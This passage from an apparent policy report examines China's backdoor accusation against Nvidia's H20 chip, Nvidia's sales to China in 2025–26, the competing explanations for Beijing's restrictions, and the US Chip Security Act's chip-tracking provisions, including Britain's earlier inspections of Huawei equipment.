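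A buyer can also run the chips on an isolated network. Any backdoor that depends on outside contact would then be useless, but this would prove nothing about the chips' design.

### The British centre that inspected Huawei's equipment

Britain tried source-code inspection over many years with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Under a 2010 agreement between the government and the company, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) examined Huawei products used in British networks. The centre is in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and belongs to an indirect subsidiary of Huawei, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021).

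Huawei owned the inspection centre, which created an obvious conflict of interest. An oversight board therefore published annual reports on the centre's work, and outside auditors checked the centre's independence. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* says that Ernst & Young found no major concerns about the centre's ability to operate independently of Huawei's headquarters.

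In an early report, the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board concluded that the centre had provided assurance in 2015–16 that any risks to national security from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated".

In 2018 the board said it could give only "limited assurance". One reason, Commsrisk explained, was that the software running in British networks might differ from the software the centre had examined. The government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wanted inspectors to be able to check routinely that the installed binary matched one built from the source code they held. Huawei also had too little control over security-critical software from other suppliers, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*.

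The following year the board reported further significant problems in Huawei's engineering. It did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them, according to Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), but it again gave only limited assurance about the long-term risks. In 2020 it described a security flaw of "national significance" and said it had seen nothing to make it confident that Huawei could complete its planned repairs, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. In its 2021 report, the board found considerable progress in some areas but "no overall improvement" in software engineering and cybersecurity quality over three years, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

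The inspections exposed specific defects that Huawei could then try to fix, but they didn't settle whether Britain could trust the company. Careless code makes a deliberate backdoor harder to recognise, because the backdoor could look like another mistake. A foreign intelligence agency could also exploit an accidental flaw. So the board's finding about state interference didn't mean the equipment was safe.

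Inspectors also couldn't predict how a supplier's products would change. In July 2020, after about a decade of inspections, the British government ordered telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had cut off some of Huawei's chip supply, and the NCSC doubted that it could vouch for products built with replacement parts.

A similar centre for Nvidia's chips in China would face further difficulties. Source code that helps inspectors look for backdoors can also help an intelligence agency find accidental flaws to use against Nvidia's customers in other countries. The US government would probably object for that reason, and Nvidia would not want its designs to reach Chinese competitors. Fleet Intelligence's published code avoids these problems because it reveals little about the chip.

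### What became public

Huang's remarks in August 2025 indicate that Nvidia had responded to the Chinese government, but neither Nvidia nor the CAC appears to have published the company's submissions. No independent audit of the H20 appears to be public as of December 2026 either.

Chinese companies owned large numbers of H20s, so Chinese authorities and laboratories could have looked for a backdoor without Nvidia's permission. They could have recorded the chips' network traffic, studied their firmware or taken some apart. The lack of any published finding is only mild evidence in Nvidia's favour, because an agency that found a backdoor might keep quiet to avoid revealing its methods or to learn who was using it.

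## Chinese purchases afterwards and the competing explanations

### H20 sales after July 2025

Chinese companies were scrambling to order H20s two weeks before the summons, according to *Chinese firms rush to buy Nvidia AI chips* (2025), a Reuters report published in The Star. Nvidia had set up a list where companies could register as potential buyers, and ByteDance and Tencent were submitting applications.

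Very few of those orders became sales. Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in the quarter to 27 July 2025, although it sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. It left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter, but estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth to China if "geopolitical" problems went away, Fortune reported. It sold about $50 million worth that quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). That was about 1% of its H20 sales in the quarter to April, and about 0.1% of its reported data-centre revenue of $51.2 billion.

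Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November 2025 that sizable orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). "Geopolitics" could refer to either the US or the Chinese government. In August, Nvidia was still waiting for its first H20 licence, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*. Thousands of applications were stuck at the Commerce Department's export bureau, which had lost many staff. Washington was therefore holding up sales while Beijing was discouraging them. But the US government had begun issuing licences by the end of August, so American delays can't easily explain why sales stayed so low until late October.

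Nvidia also stopped making the chip. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reported in August 2025 that finished dies were sitting unused at Amkor, an American chip-packaging company. It put the number of idle chips at 700,000, the same number Nvidia had promised to Chinese customers, so some of them may never have been packaged.

China's share of Nvidia's revenue had been falling for years. According to Asianet Newsable, China and Hong Kong provided 26% of it in 2021, 13% in 2024 and 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025. Sales there rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, but the share fell because Nvidia was growing faster elsewhere. In 2025, however, Nvidia lost billions of dollars in H20 sales.

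### The RTX Pro 6000D and the H200

When Nvidia announced the H20's return in July 2025, it also introduced a new model for China, apparently the RTX Pro 6000D. The CAC had not publicly accused this chip of anything, but its reported instruction against the chip in September was stronger than its guidance on the H20. The Financial Times reported at the time that regulators had asked Chinese chip makers how their products compared with Nvidia's, and had concluded that Chinese chips were as good as the ones Nvidia could legally sell in China, or better.

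On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the new policy on 13 January. The bureau would now consider each application on its merits instead of presuming it would refuse. The conditions listed in the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) include a limit on exports to China and Macau of half the quantity shipped to American customers, and a requirement that an outside tester in the United States check the chips. Trump also required Nvidia to send the chips from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

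Chinese officials were less eager and held emergency meetings in December to discuss whether to let H200 chips in, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), a Reuters report. One proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips in a set ratio to H200s. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they expected to need and what for. Nvidia hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February 2026.

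Press reports in January 2026 said that Beijing had approved some purchases. By May, about ten Chinese companies had American clearance but Nvidia had delivered nothing, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that shipments had begun but were very few.

Also in July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. Beijing wanted them to give priority to Chinese processors for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the summary in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026.

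| Quarter ending | Nvidia's sales of Hopper chips to China |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion (H20) |
| 27 July 2025 | None (H20) |
| October 2025 | About $50 million (H20) |
| July 2026 | Under $1 billion (H200) |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion (all licensed Hopper products) |

The July 2026 figure is an upper limit. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times investigation, reported that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia's total revenue that quarter was $96.2 billion. Nvidia has not disclosed how much of the $2.4 billion came from the H200.

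Nvidia stopped the sales just as they were recovering. On 17 November 2026, Kress said the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data centre products to China", The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She didn't explain why. She was interim chief executive because Jensen Huang had resigned days earlier in a scandal connected to a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. He returned after 11 days, Eastland reported for Bloomberg.

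There are several possible reasons for the halt. The day before Kress spoke, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule restricting exports to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Nvidia was also under pressure from Congress, and Beijing was still blocking most imports. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress's statement does not connect the decision to the backdoor accusation.

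### The 879,868 licensed chips

Two days after Kress's announcement, the press reported a much larger number. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced that Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, had used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish information about licence applications for Nvidia and AMD chips. According to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026), the documents showed that BIS had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications as of 11 May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the companies had asked to ship.

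This figure counts approved chips, including AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. Half of Tencent's 150,000 approved chips were AMD's. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reported that orders for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi were all marked "not shipped". Nvidia said that the licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes", according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

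Chips can also be held up after they leave Nvidia and before they reach the buyer. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. One of Reuters' sources said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the previous few months.

Nvidia's sales figures suggest that it hadn't yet been paid for most of the Hong Kong stock. If the $2.4 billion had covered all 600,000 chips, each would have cost only $4,000. According to CNA's figures, a server with eight H200s cost roughly $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, or about $37,500 per chip including the rest of the server. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. This rough estimate fits the report that several companies received about 10,000 each much better than it fits 600,000 or 879,868.

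### Demand outside official channels

Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips after the accusation. By the end of October 2026, mainland sellers were offering an eight-chip H200 server for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000), three times the price a year earlier. A server with the newer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia can't legally sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Beijing largely caused the shortage on the mainland, as 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

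Estimates of smuggling vary widely. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025. At $37,500 a chip, that would be about 27,000 chips, or a little over 100,000 a year. The number was probably lower because Blackwell chips cost more.

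Prosecutors have documented only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

Chinese companies also obtained advanced chips through overseas subsidiaries, which could buy them for data centres abroad from May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce an earlier export rule. investingLive (2026) reported that an industry source told Reuters hundreds of thousands of chips may have been exported this way before the Commerce Department acted a year later. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, and it should not be added to the smuggling figures because these exports exploited a gap in the rules.

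The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on banned Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether the chips were in China or in a data centre abroad.

### Four explanations and what they predict

Observers have suggested four reasons why Beijing turned against the H20. Officials may really have feared that Washington could track the chips or shut them down. They may have wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, or wanted something to bargain with in trade talks. They may also have been angry at American officials who boasted of selling China inferior products. If only one of these motives had been at work, Beijing would probably have behaved as follows:

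| | Fear of tracking or shutdown | Support for Chinese chips | Leverage in trade talks | Anger at American remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Possible, unless officials are protecting their methods | None needed | None, so that the accusation is easy to drop | None needed |
| H20s already installed | Inspect, isolate or remove them | Keep using them | Keep using them | Keep using them |
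| Nvidia chips it never accused | Restrict them too | Restrict those that Chinese chips can replace | Restrict or admit them as talks require | Restrict those that seem second-rate |
| Better chips with no Chinese substitute | Make no exception for speed | Admit limited numbers | Admit them in return for concessions | Welcome them |
| Timing | After news of American tracking plans | As Chinese chips improve | Around negotiations | Soon after the remarks, then fading |

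### Fear of tracking or shutdown

The lack of a published finding is only weak evidence against this explanation. The CAC's public silence towards companies already running H20s is stronger evidence, because officials who believed the US government could switch those chips off would have had good reason to act. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, has also said he doubts that the H20 had a deliberate backdoor.

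However, officials can fear a backdoor that doesn't exist, or one that Washington might require later. People close to the CAC described the fear of a future backdoor to George Chen, and it fits Beijing's behaviour better. Holding back new orders would limit China's dependence on Nvidia, while companies could keep using their existing H20s until there was some sign of trouble. This fear would also explain why the guidance was strictest for government and security work, and why Beijing later restricted the RTX Pro 6000D, which also depends on Nvidia's drivers. The timing fits too, because the summons came eight days after the White House recommended location verification.

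The H200 is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because Beijing had at least as much reason to refuse it as the H20 but let some in. The two chips are closely related, so a weakness in one could well exist in the other. The American terms also sent every H200 through the United States for testing, which would have given American agencies an opportunity to tamper with the chips that a direct shipment from Taiwan would not.

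Beijing's preference for using H200s in training makes some sense on security grounds. If Washington shut down a company's training chips, its next model would be delayed, whereas shutting down the chips that run its finished models would immediately interrupt service to customers. A cap on the number of H200s would limit the damage in either case. But Beijing had a simpler reason for this preference, which was that Chinese chips were better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

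### Support for Chinese chips

Chinese officials were already urging companies to choose domestic chips over the H20 in September 2024, ten months before the summons. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader pattern in which China restricts foreign companies' access to its market as its own companies become more capable. This pattern fits the reported conclusion in September 2025 that Chinese chips had caught up with Nvidia's legal exports, the proposal to tie H200 purchases to Chinese chips, and the later request to use Chinese processors for inference.

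Industrial policy also explains why Beijing was readier to admit the H200 than the less powerful H20. The H20 was weak at training but good at inference, so it competed directly with the chips that Chinese companies could make. The H200 could do work that no Chinese chip could do as well. A government that wanted to build up its own chip makers without crippling its AI developers would keep out the H20 and ration the H200, which is roughly what Beijing did.

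The weak point in this explanation is supply. Nvidia had promised about 700,000 H20s in the summer of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* gave an estimate that SMIC would make only 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors that year. The estimate covers a single model and assumes that SMIC's output had not grown since 2024, so total Chinese production may have been much higher. But Chinese chip makers probably couldn't have replaced all the missing H20s straight away, and many customers preferred Nvidia's CUDA software.

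Huawei could make up for slower chips by using more of them, but that would make a chip shortage worse. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system outperformed Nvidia's NVL72 server but needed more than five times as many chips.

Beijing may have accepted a shortage to give Chinese chip makers guaranteed customers. Factories need orders before they can expand, and Chinese companies would have little reason to adapt their software to domestic chips if they could buy as many Nvidia chips as they liked. But the shortage was expensive by late 2026, when some buyers faced triple the previous year's price for an H200 server, so Beijing plausibly also had another reason to keep the chips out.

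### Leverage in trade talks

Both governments had made chips part of their wider negotiations. Trump allowed H200 exports to China after trade talks between the two countries. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip", Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Beijing could also have been using access to its market to bargain. China's market regulator announced its antimonopoly finding against Nvidia on 15 September 2025, while Chinese and American negotiators were meeting in Madrid.

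An accusation with no published finding is also useful in a negotiation, because the regulator can drop it without contradicting itself. But there is no public sign that Chinese negotiators offered to drop the H20 accusation in return for anything.

The main problem with explaining the accusation as a bargaining tactic is that Beijing did not relax when Washington gave ground. In December 2025 Washington offered a far better chip than the H20, and Beijing kept it out for most of the next year. Chinese officials may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, which Nvidia wanted to sell and Trump never approved. They may also have been saving the import approvals for Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, but that would have meant going almost a year without chips their own companies badly wanted.

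Beijing did not want Washington to cut off the supply of chips. In November 2026 Chinese officials warned that further American restrictions would disrupt supply chains. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said that the new rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China". Beijing seems to have wanted to control the flow of American chips itself. That control would be as useful for industrial policy as for trade talks.

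### Anger at American remarks

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made his "4th best" remark on 15 July 2025, he added that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. In August the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting and that this prompted regulators to discourage H20 purchases.

The timing fits well, since the summons came 16 days after Lutnick spoke. Anger at his remarks could also explain why Yuyuan Tantian complained that the H20 was not technologically advanced. The complaint made sense as a reply to Lutnick, who had boasted of much the same thing.

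Lutnick's remarks probably affected when Beijing acted and how publicly, but they are a poor explanation for a policy that lasted more than a year. Anger does not explain the pressure on buyers in 2024 or Beijing's conduct in 2026. Beijing still restricted the H200, a much better chip than the H20. The H200 could also have seemed insulting, because by late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's best, but taking offence would not lead officials to divide chips between training and inference.

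### Where the motives overlap

Lutnick's remarks about making China's developers dependent on American chips also gave Chinese leaders a practical reason to buy fewer of them, whether or not anyone felt insulted. Such dependence would make a remote shutdown more damaging, take customers away from Chinese chip makers and weaken Beijing's position in trade talks. An official could worry about dependence without deciding which of these problems mattered most.

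Different parts of the government may also have had different motives. The CAC, a security regulator, and the NDRC, an economic planner, could have agreed on what to do about the H20 for separate reasons.

Support for Chinese chips explains more of the facts than the other three explanations do. It explains the pressure before the summons, the restriction of a chip about which the CAC made no accusation, and the limited approval of the H200. Fear of a future shutdown fits most of the same facts, and officials probably felt some of it. The public evidence can't show whether Beijing would have restricted the H20 if Congress had never proposed tracking, because the campaign for domestic chips was already under way when the Chip Security Act appeared.

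American policy also makes the comparison harder. Washington limited the number of H200s, taxed them and took months to license them, so low sales in early 2026 are not a reliable measure of what Beijing wanted. The Hong Kong stockpile is better evidence because those chips needed only Chinese approval.

Beijing's treatment of the RTX Pro 5500, a less powerful graphics card that complies with American export rules, may be a larger test of these explanations. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. The accusation against the H20 evidently did not deter these companies, which know Nvidia's products best. Letting all the cards in would suggest that neither fear of a shutdown nor support for Chinese chips is a firm policy, while blocking them would be consistent with both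 explanations.

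## Chip tracking in Washington after the accusations

China's accusation did not visibly weaken support for chip tracking in Congress. When the CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025, the Chip Security Act was still in committee. Eight months later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it with no votes against, and by December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Its sponsors softened the bill, but they seem to have made most of the important concessions before the summons.

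### When the kill-switch clause appeared

The replacement text dated 15 July 2025, sixteen days before the summons, included the clause specifying that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing. The date comes from the draft's heading. Someone could have edited the text later without updating the heading, but nothing suggests that anyone did.

The same U.S. congressional draft proposed deleting the study of ways to "modify the functionality" of smuggled chips, the part of the original bill closest to the CAC's "remote shutdown". It also let exporters use audits or company certifications instead of a technical check. However, the May version was still the official text, so it was the one the CAC could cite.

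These changes were probably aimed at American companies. The draft also raised the possibility of faster export licensing in return for better security, and it exempted companies that only manufacture chips for others. These provisions would matter to Nvidia and its suppliers but would do little to reassure a Chinese regulator.

In late August 2025, four weeks after the summons, the bill's main House sponsor drafted a version for that year's defence legislation (Huizenga, 2025, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*). The draft was unfinished, with the drafters' questions still in brackets, but the wording of the bill's kill-switch clause was almost unchanged. Its preamble named the diversion of chips to China as the problem and did not mention the Chinese accusation.

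No sponsor of the bill appears to have publicly linked the clause to the H20. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an outside supporter of the bill, did use the clause to answer Nvidia's "no kill switches" post.

### What the committee approved

The committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Huizenga's press release *UNANIMOUS*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote instead. A committee can take a voice vote and then a recorded one, which may explain the difference.

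*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version at length and compares its deadlines with those in the May 2025 version. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a revised text for the 2027 defence bill. The table compares the three versions.

| | May 2025 | March 2026, committee | June 2026, for the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
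| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must verify | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Same as March |
| Limit on the requirement | Feasible and appropriate techniques | Also "to the maximum extent practicable" | Also consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports to BIS | Required when a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | Required when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Commerce may require them in the same case |
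| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Mechanisms the study finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The 2026 versions require less information about each chip. A "destination of concern" is a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Department names. A ping from Singapore that rules out China would therefore satisfy the requirement, even if it couldn't show whether the chip was in Singapore or Malaysia.

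Exporters may not need a ping, because the June text also allows periodic inspections or inventories, attestations (statements from a company that it can account for its chips) and other methods that Commerce finds reliable. The company making the statement must be American, a subsidiary of an American company or one that Commerce trusts, and it must keep secure control of the chips until their disposal. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might comply this way without running any new software on its chips.

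It is less clear whether companies could choose the method themselves. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, says they could. Rehman, who has no legal training, reads the bill as leaving the choice to Commerce. The June text supports Rehman's reading because it lets Commerce require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could accept a signed statement from a company in Japan but require pings in Malaysia.

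Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. But the word doesn't rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could address the problem in its regulations.

The committee's version made the reporting rule stricter in one respect. The 2025 text required a company to report credible information that something was wrong. The committee's version would require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A data centre with a poor connection could therefore be reported to BIS without any evidence against it. The June text let Commerce decide whether to require this report.

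The June text also keeps the provision for a government record of where each chip is and who uses it. The 2025 version would have required only licence holders to supply information for the record. The June text extends that requirement to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding an exported chip.

The kill-switch clause is in the drafts from before and after the committee vote, so the committee's version presumably had it too. The clause still doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring a kill switch, but the other changes make one much less likely. The June text drops the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, and it would let Commerce require further mechanisms but not oblige it to. An official who wanted a kill switch would have to rely on a general phrase about "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

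The clause on hardware also changed. The July 2025 draft said that nothing in it directed Commerce to require "hardware-based" location checks. The June 2026 text limits this to checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This wording more clearly leaves room for ping-based location verification, which can use the private key already inside a chip.

One provision of the June text directs Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that restrict sending data abroad, and to be flexible where those countries' laws require it. Many countries, including China, have such laws, but the provision does not mention China.

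### The argument about trust

American chip companies opposed the bill more effectively than the CAC did. Three weeks before the committee vote, the Semiconductor Industry Association published *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), in which its president, John Neuffer, said the association could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing to require complex, costly and unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips.

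DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes a similar argument. It accepts that companies can have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but objects to a government mandate because it would create the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. On this view, customers might accept a location check that Nvidia sells as a service but distrust the same check once American law requires it.

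The H20 affair seems to support this argument only weakly. A foreign government had cited American tracking proposals as a reason to distrust an American chip, but it was already urging companies to buy Chinese chips, so its response is a poor guide to how customers in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates would react. The association and other trade groups had been warning Congress about lost trust since before the summons, so they did not get the idea from the CAC.

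The sponsors replied mainly that smuggling had made the existing system untenable. Committee chairman Brian Mast said that if the United States was going to export advanced AI chips, it needed confidence that they would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The Office of Senator Cotton conceded in a letter about the smuggling cases that "no tool is foolproof" but argued that past concealment methods called for more modern solutions. Huizenga presented the bill as "scaling up best security practices" and said it supported the White House's AI Action Plan (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*).

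They also argued that tracking could increase exports. The preamble to the 2025 bill said that better security could allow looser controls and larger shipments to partner countries, and the June 2026 text directs Commerce to recommend such changes. Six companies made the same argument in a letter to congressional leaders in June. The letter said that customers and manufacturers would be more confident of complying with the rules, which would increase sales and speed up export approvals, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

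This reply addresses whether Washington can trust foreign buyers, but the association was worried that those buyers would not trust American chips. A Malaysian company that fears American surveillance is not reassured when Congress worries less about smuggling. It might still prefer a tracked chip to none. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that without verification, Washington may block shipments to regions where smuggling is a high risk, which would also push customers toward Chinese suppliers. This argument is good where the alternative is a ban, but weaker for a customer who can already buy Nvidia's chips without a location check.

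Supporters respond to the objection that the technology is "untested" by pointing to the demonstration on H100s, and Transformer reports that it already has commercial uses. The Action Fund complains of a catch-22, because trade groups want proof at global scale before they will accept a requirement to deploy the technology. But a demonstration with cooperative operators doesn't show how well the checks would work against a smuggler who controls the network, so the association's objection had some merit. The bill addresses that objection only partly, by allowing audits and company statements.

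### What Nvidia reportedly told Foster

In an interview with MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, Foster said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the bill's anti-smuggling measures. Their reaction in technical discussions had been "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia belongs to the association that had called the measures potentially infeasible.

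Foster said the representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account or respond to requests for comment on it. Foster is one of the bill's main supporters, so he had a reason to report the conversation as favourably as possible. It is also unclear which measures the representatives meant. A company can comply with the 2026 versions of the bill by arranging an audit, so "of course" might have been a fairly modest claim.

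Still, the account is plausible. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop", but doesn't give a source. Nvidia's monitoring software could already indicate which country a chip was in. The association might also be right about some other members, whose chips may lack the security features that Nvidia's have.

Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia didn't adopt tracking voluntarily. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that when MIT Technology Review questioned Nvidia in October, the company sent a statement calling the known diversion of chips insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. This argument concerns whether tracking is worthwhile and leaves open whether Nvidia could do it. Eighteen days after the interview, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud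 companies outside the United States to use its monitoring software.

Cost seems a weak objection to ping-based checks. In September 2026 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that they were the cheapest of the methods the bill allows, Infobae reported, citing MIT Technology Review. The reported finding doesn't include a price. The ranking makes sense, because inspectors have to travel to each site and return regularly, while one landmark server can check chips in many data centres.

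Earlier work by IAPS estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The later estimate for a large network of landmarks is much higher, but both sums are small compared with the value of the chips. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would cost the federal government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, not including what companies would spend to comply.

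MIT Technology Review also described pings as the hardest option to evade. If pings are both the cheapest option and the hardest to evade, Commerce would have good reason to prefer them for data centres connected to the internet. The choice of methods in the bill might then matter mainly for isolated sites and for companies that Commerce already trusts.

### Diversion cases and the defence bill

Smuggling prosecutions explain the Chip Security Act's progress much better than Beijing's statements do. A House committee passed the bill a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, and Bloomberg Government wrote that the case had given the bill new urgency. John Moolenaar, a co-sponsor, cited the charges against three people accused of conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. The committee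 he chairs also pointed to a November 2025 indictment over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Moolenaar's committee had earlier reported that DeepSeek used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

Another case drew attention in November 2026, when American authorities were criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer, over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed said it complied with export laws and would cooperate. Foster told MIT Technology Review that the case had increased his colleagues' support for the bill, and he predicted strong political pressure on companies to verify where their chips were.

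By then the bill could become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the American military each year. Congress has passed this act every year for decades, so legislators often attach other bills to it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027 by mid-October. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported in November that the Senate version contained the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, promised to work to keep them in the final version. The bills' chances also improved because his party had just won control of the next Congress.

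The White House's position was less clear. In July 2025 it recommended exploring location verification, but by November 2026 it had not endorsed any of the three bills. In 2025 it backed Nvidia's successful campaign to remove another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence package.

On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved including the three bills in the final package. He was the last legislator whose agreement they needed. Unnamed people familiar with the talks said that the bills had changed very little. As of that report, the text of the package was not public and Congress still had to pass it, but the Chip Security Act was very likely to become law.

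If the final text keeps the June timetable and the president signs it in late December, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms in July 2027 and propose rules in September. The requirement would take effect by December 2027. The first study of further mechanisms would be due by December 2028, with yearly follow-ups until 2031. Commerce would have two years after each study to require the mechanisms recommended in it, so the last additions could come as late as the end of 2033.

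One of the companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Nvidia had also stopped shipping H200s there. If this bill and the tracking bill both pass, the tracking requirement would at first apply mostly to customers outside China.

Beijing repeatedly denounced the three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. There is no sign that the bills lost votes as a result. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three, said on 3 December that every exported chip should carry a tag showing which country it had gone to. Her remark would have supported the CAC's case better than most of what American legislators were saying in July 2025.

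### Foster's plan for operating licences

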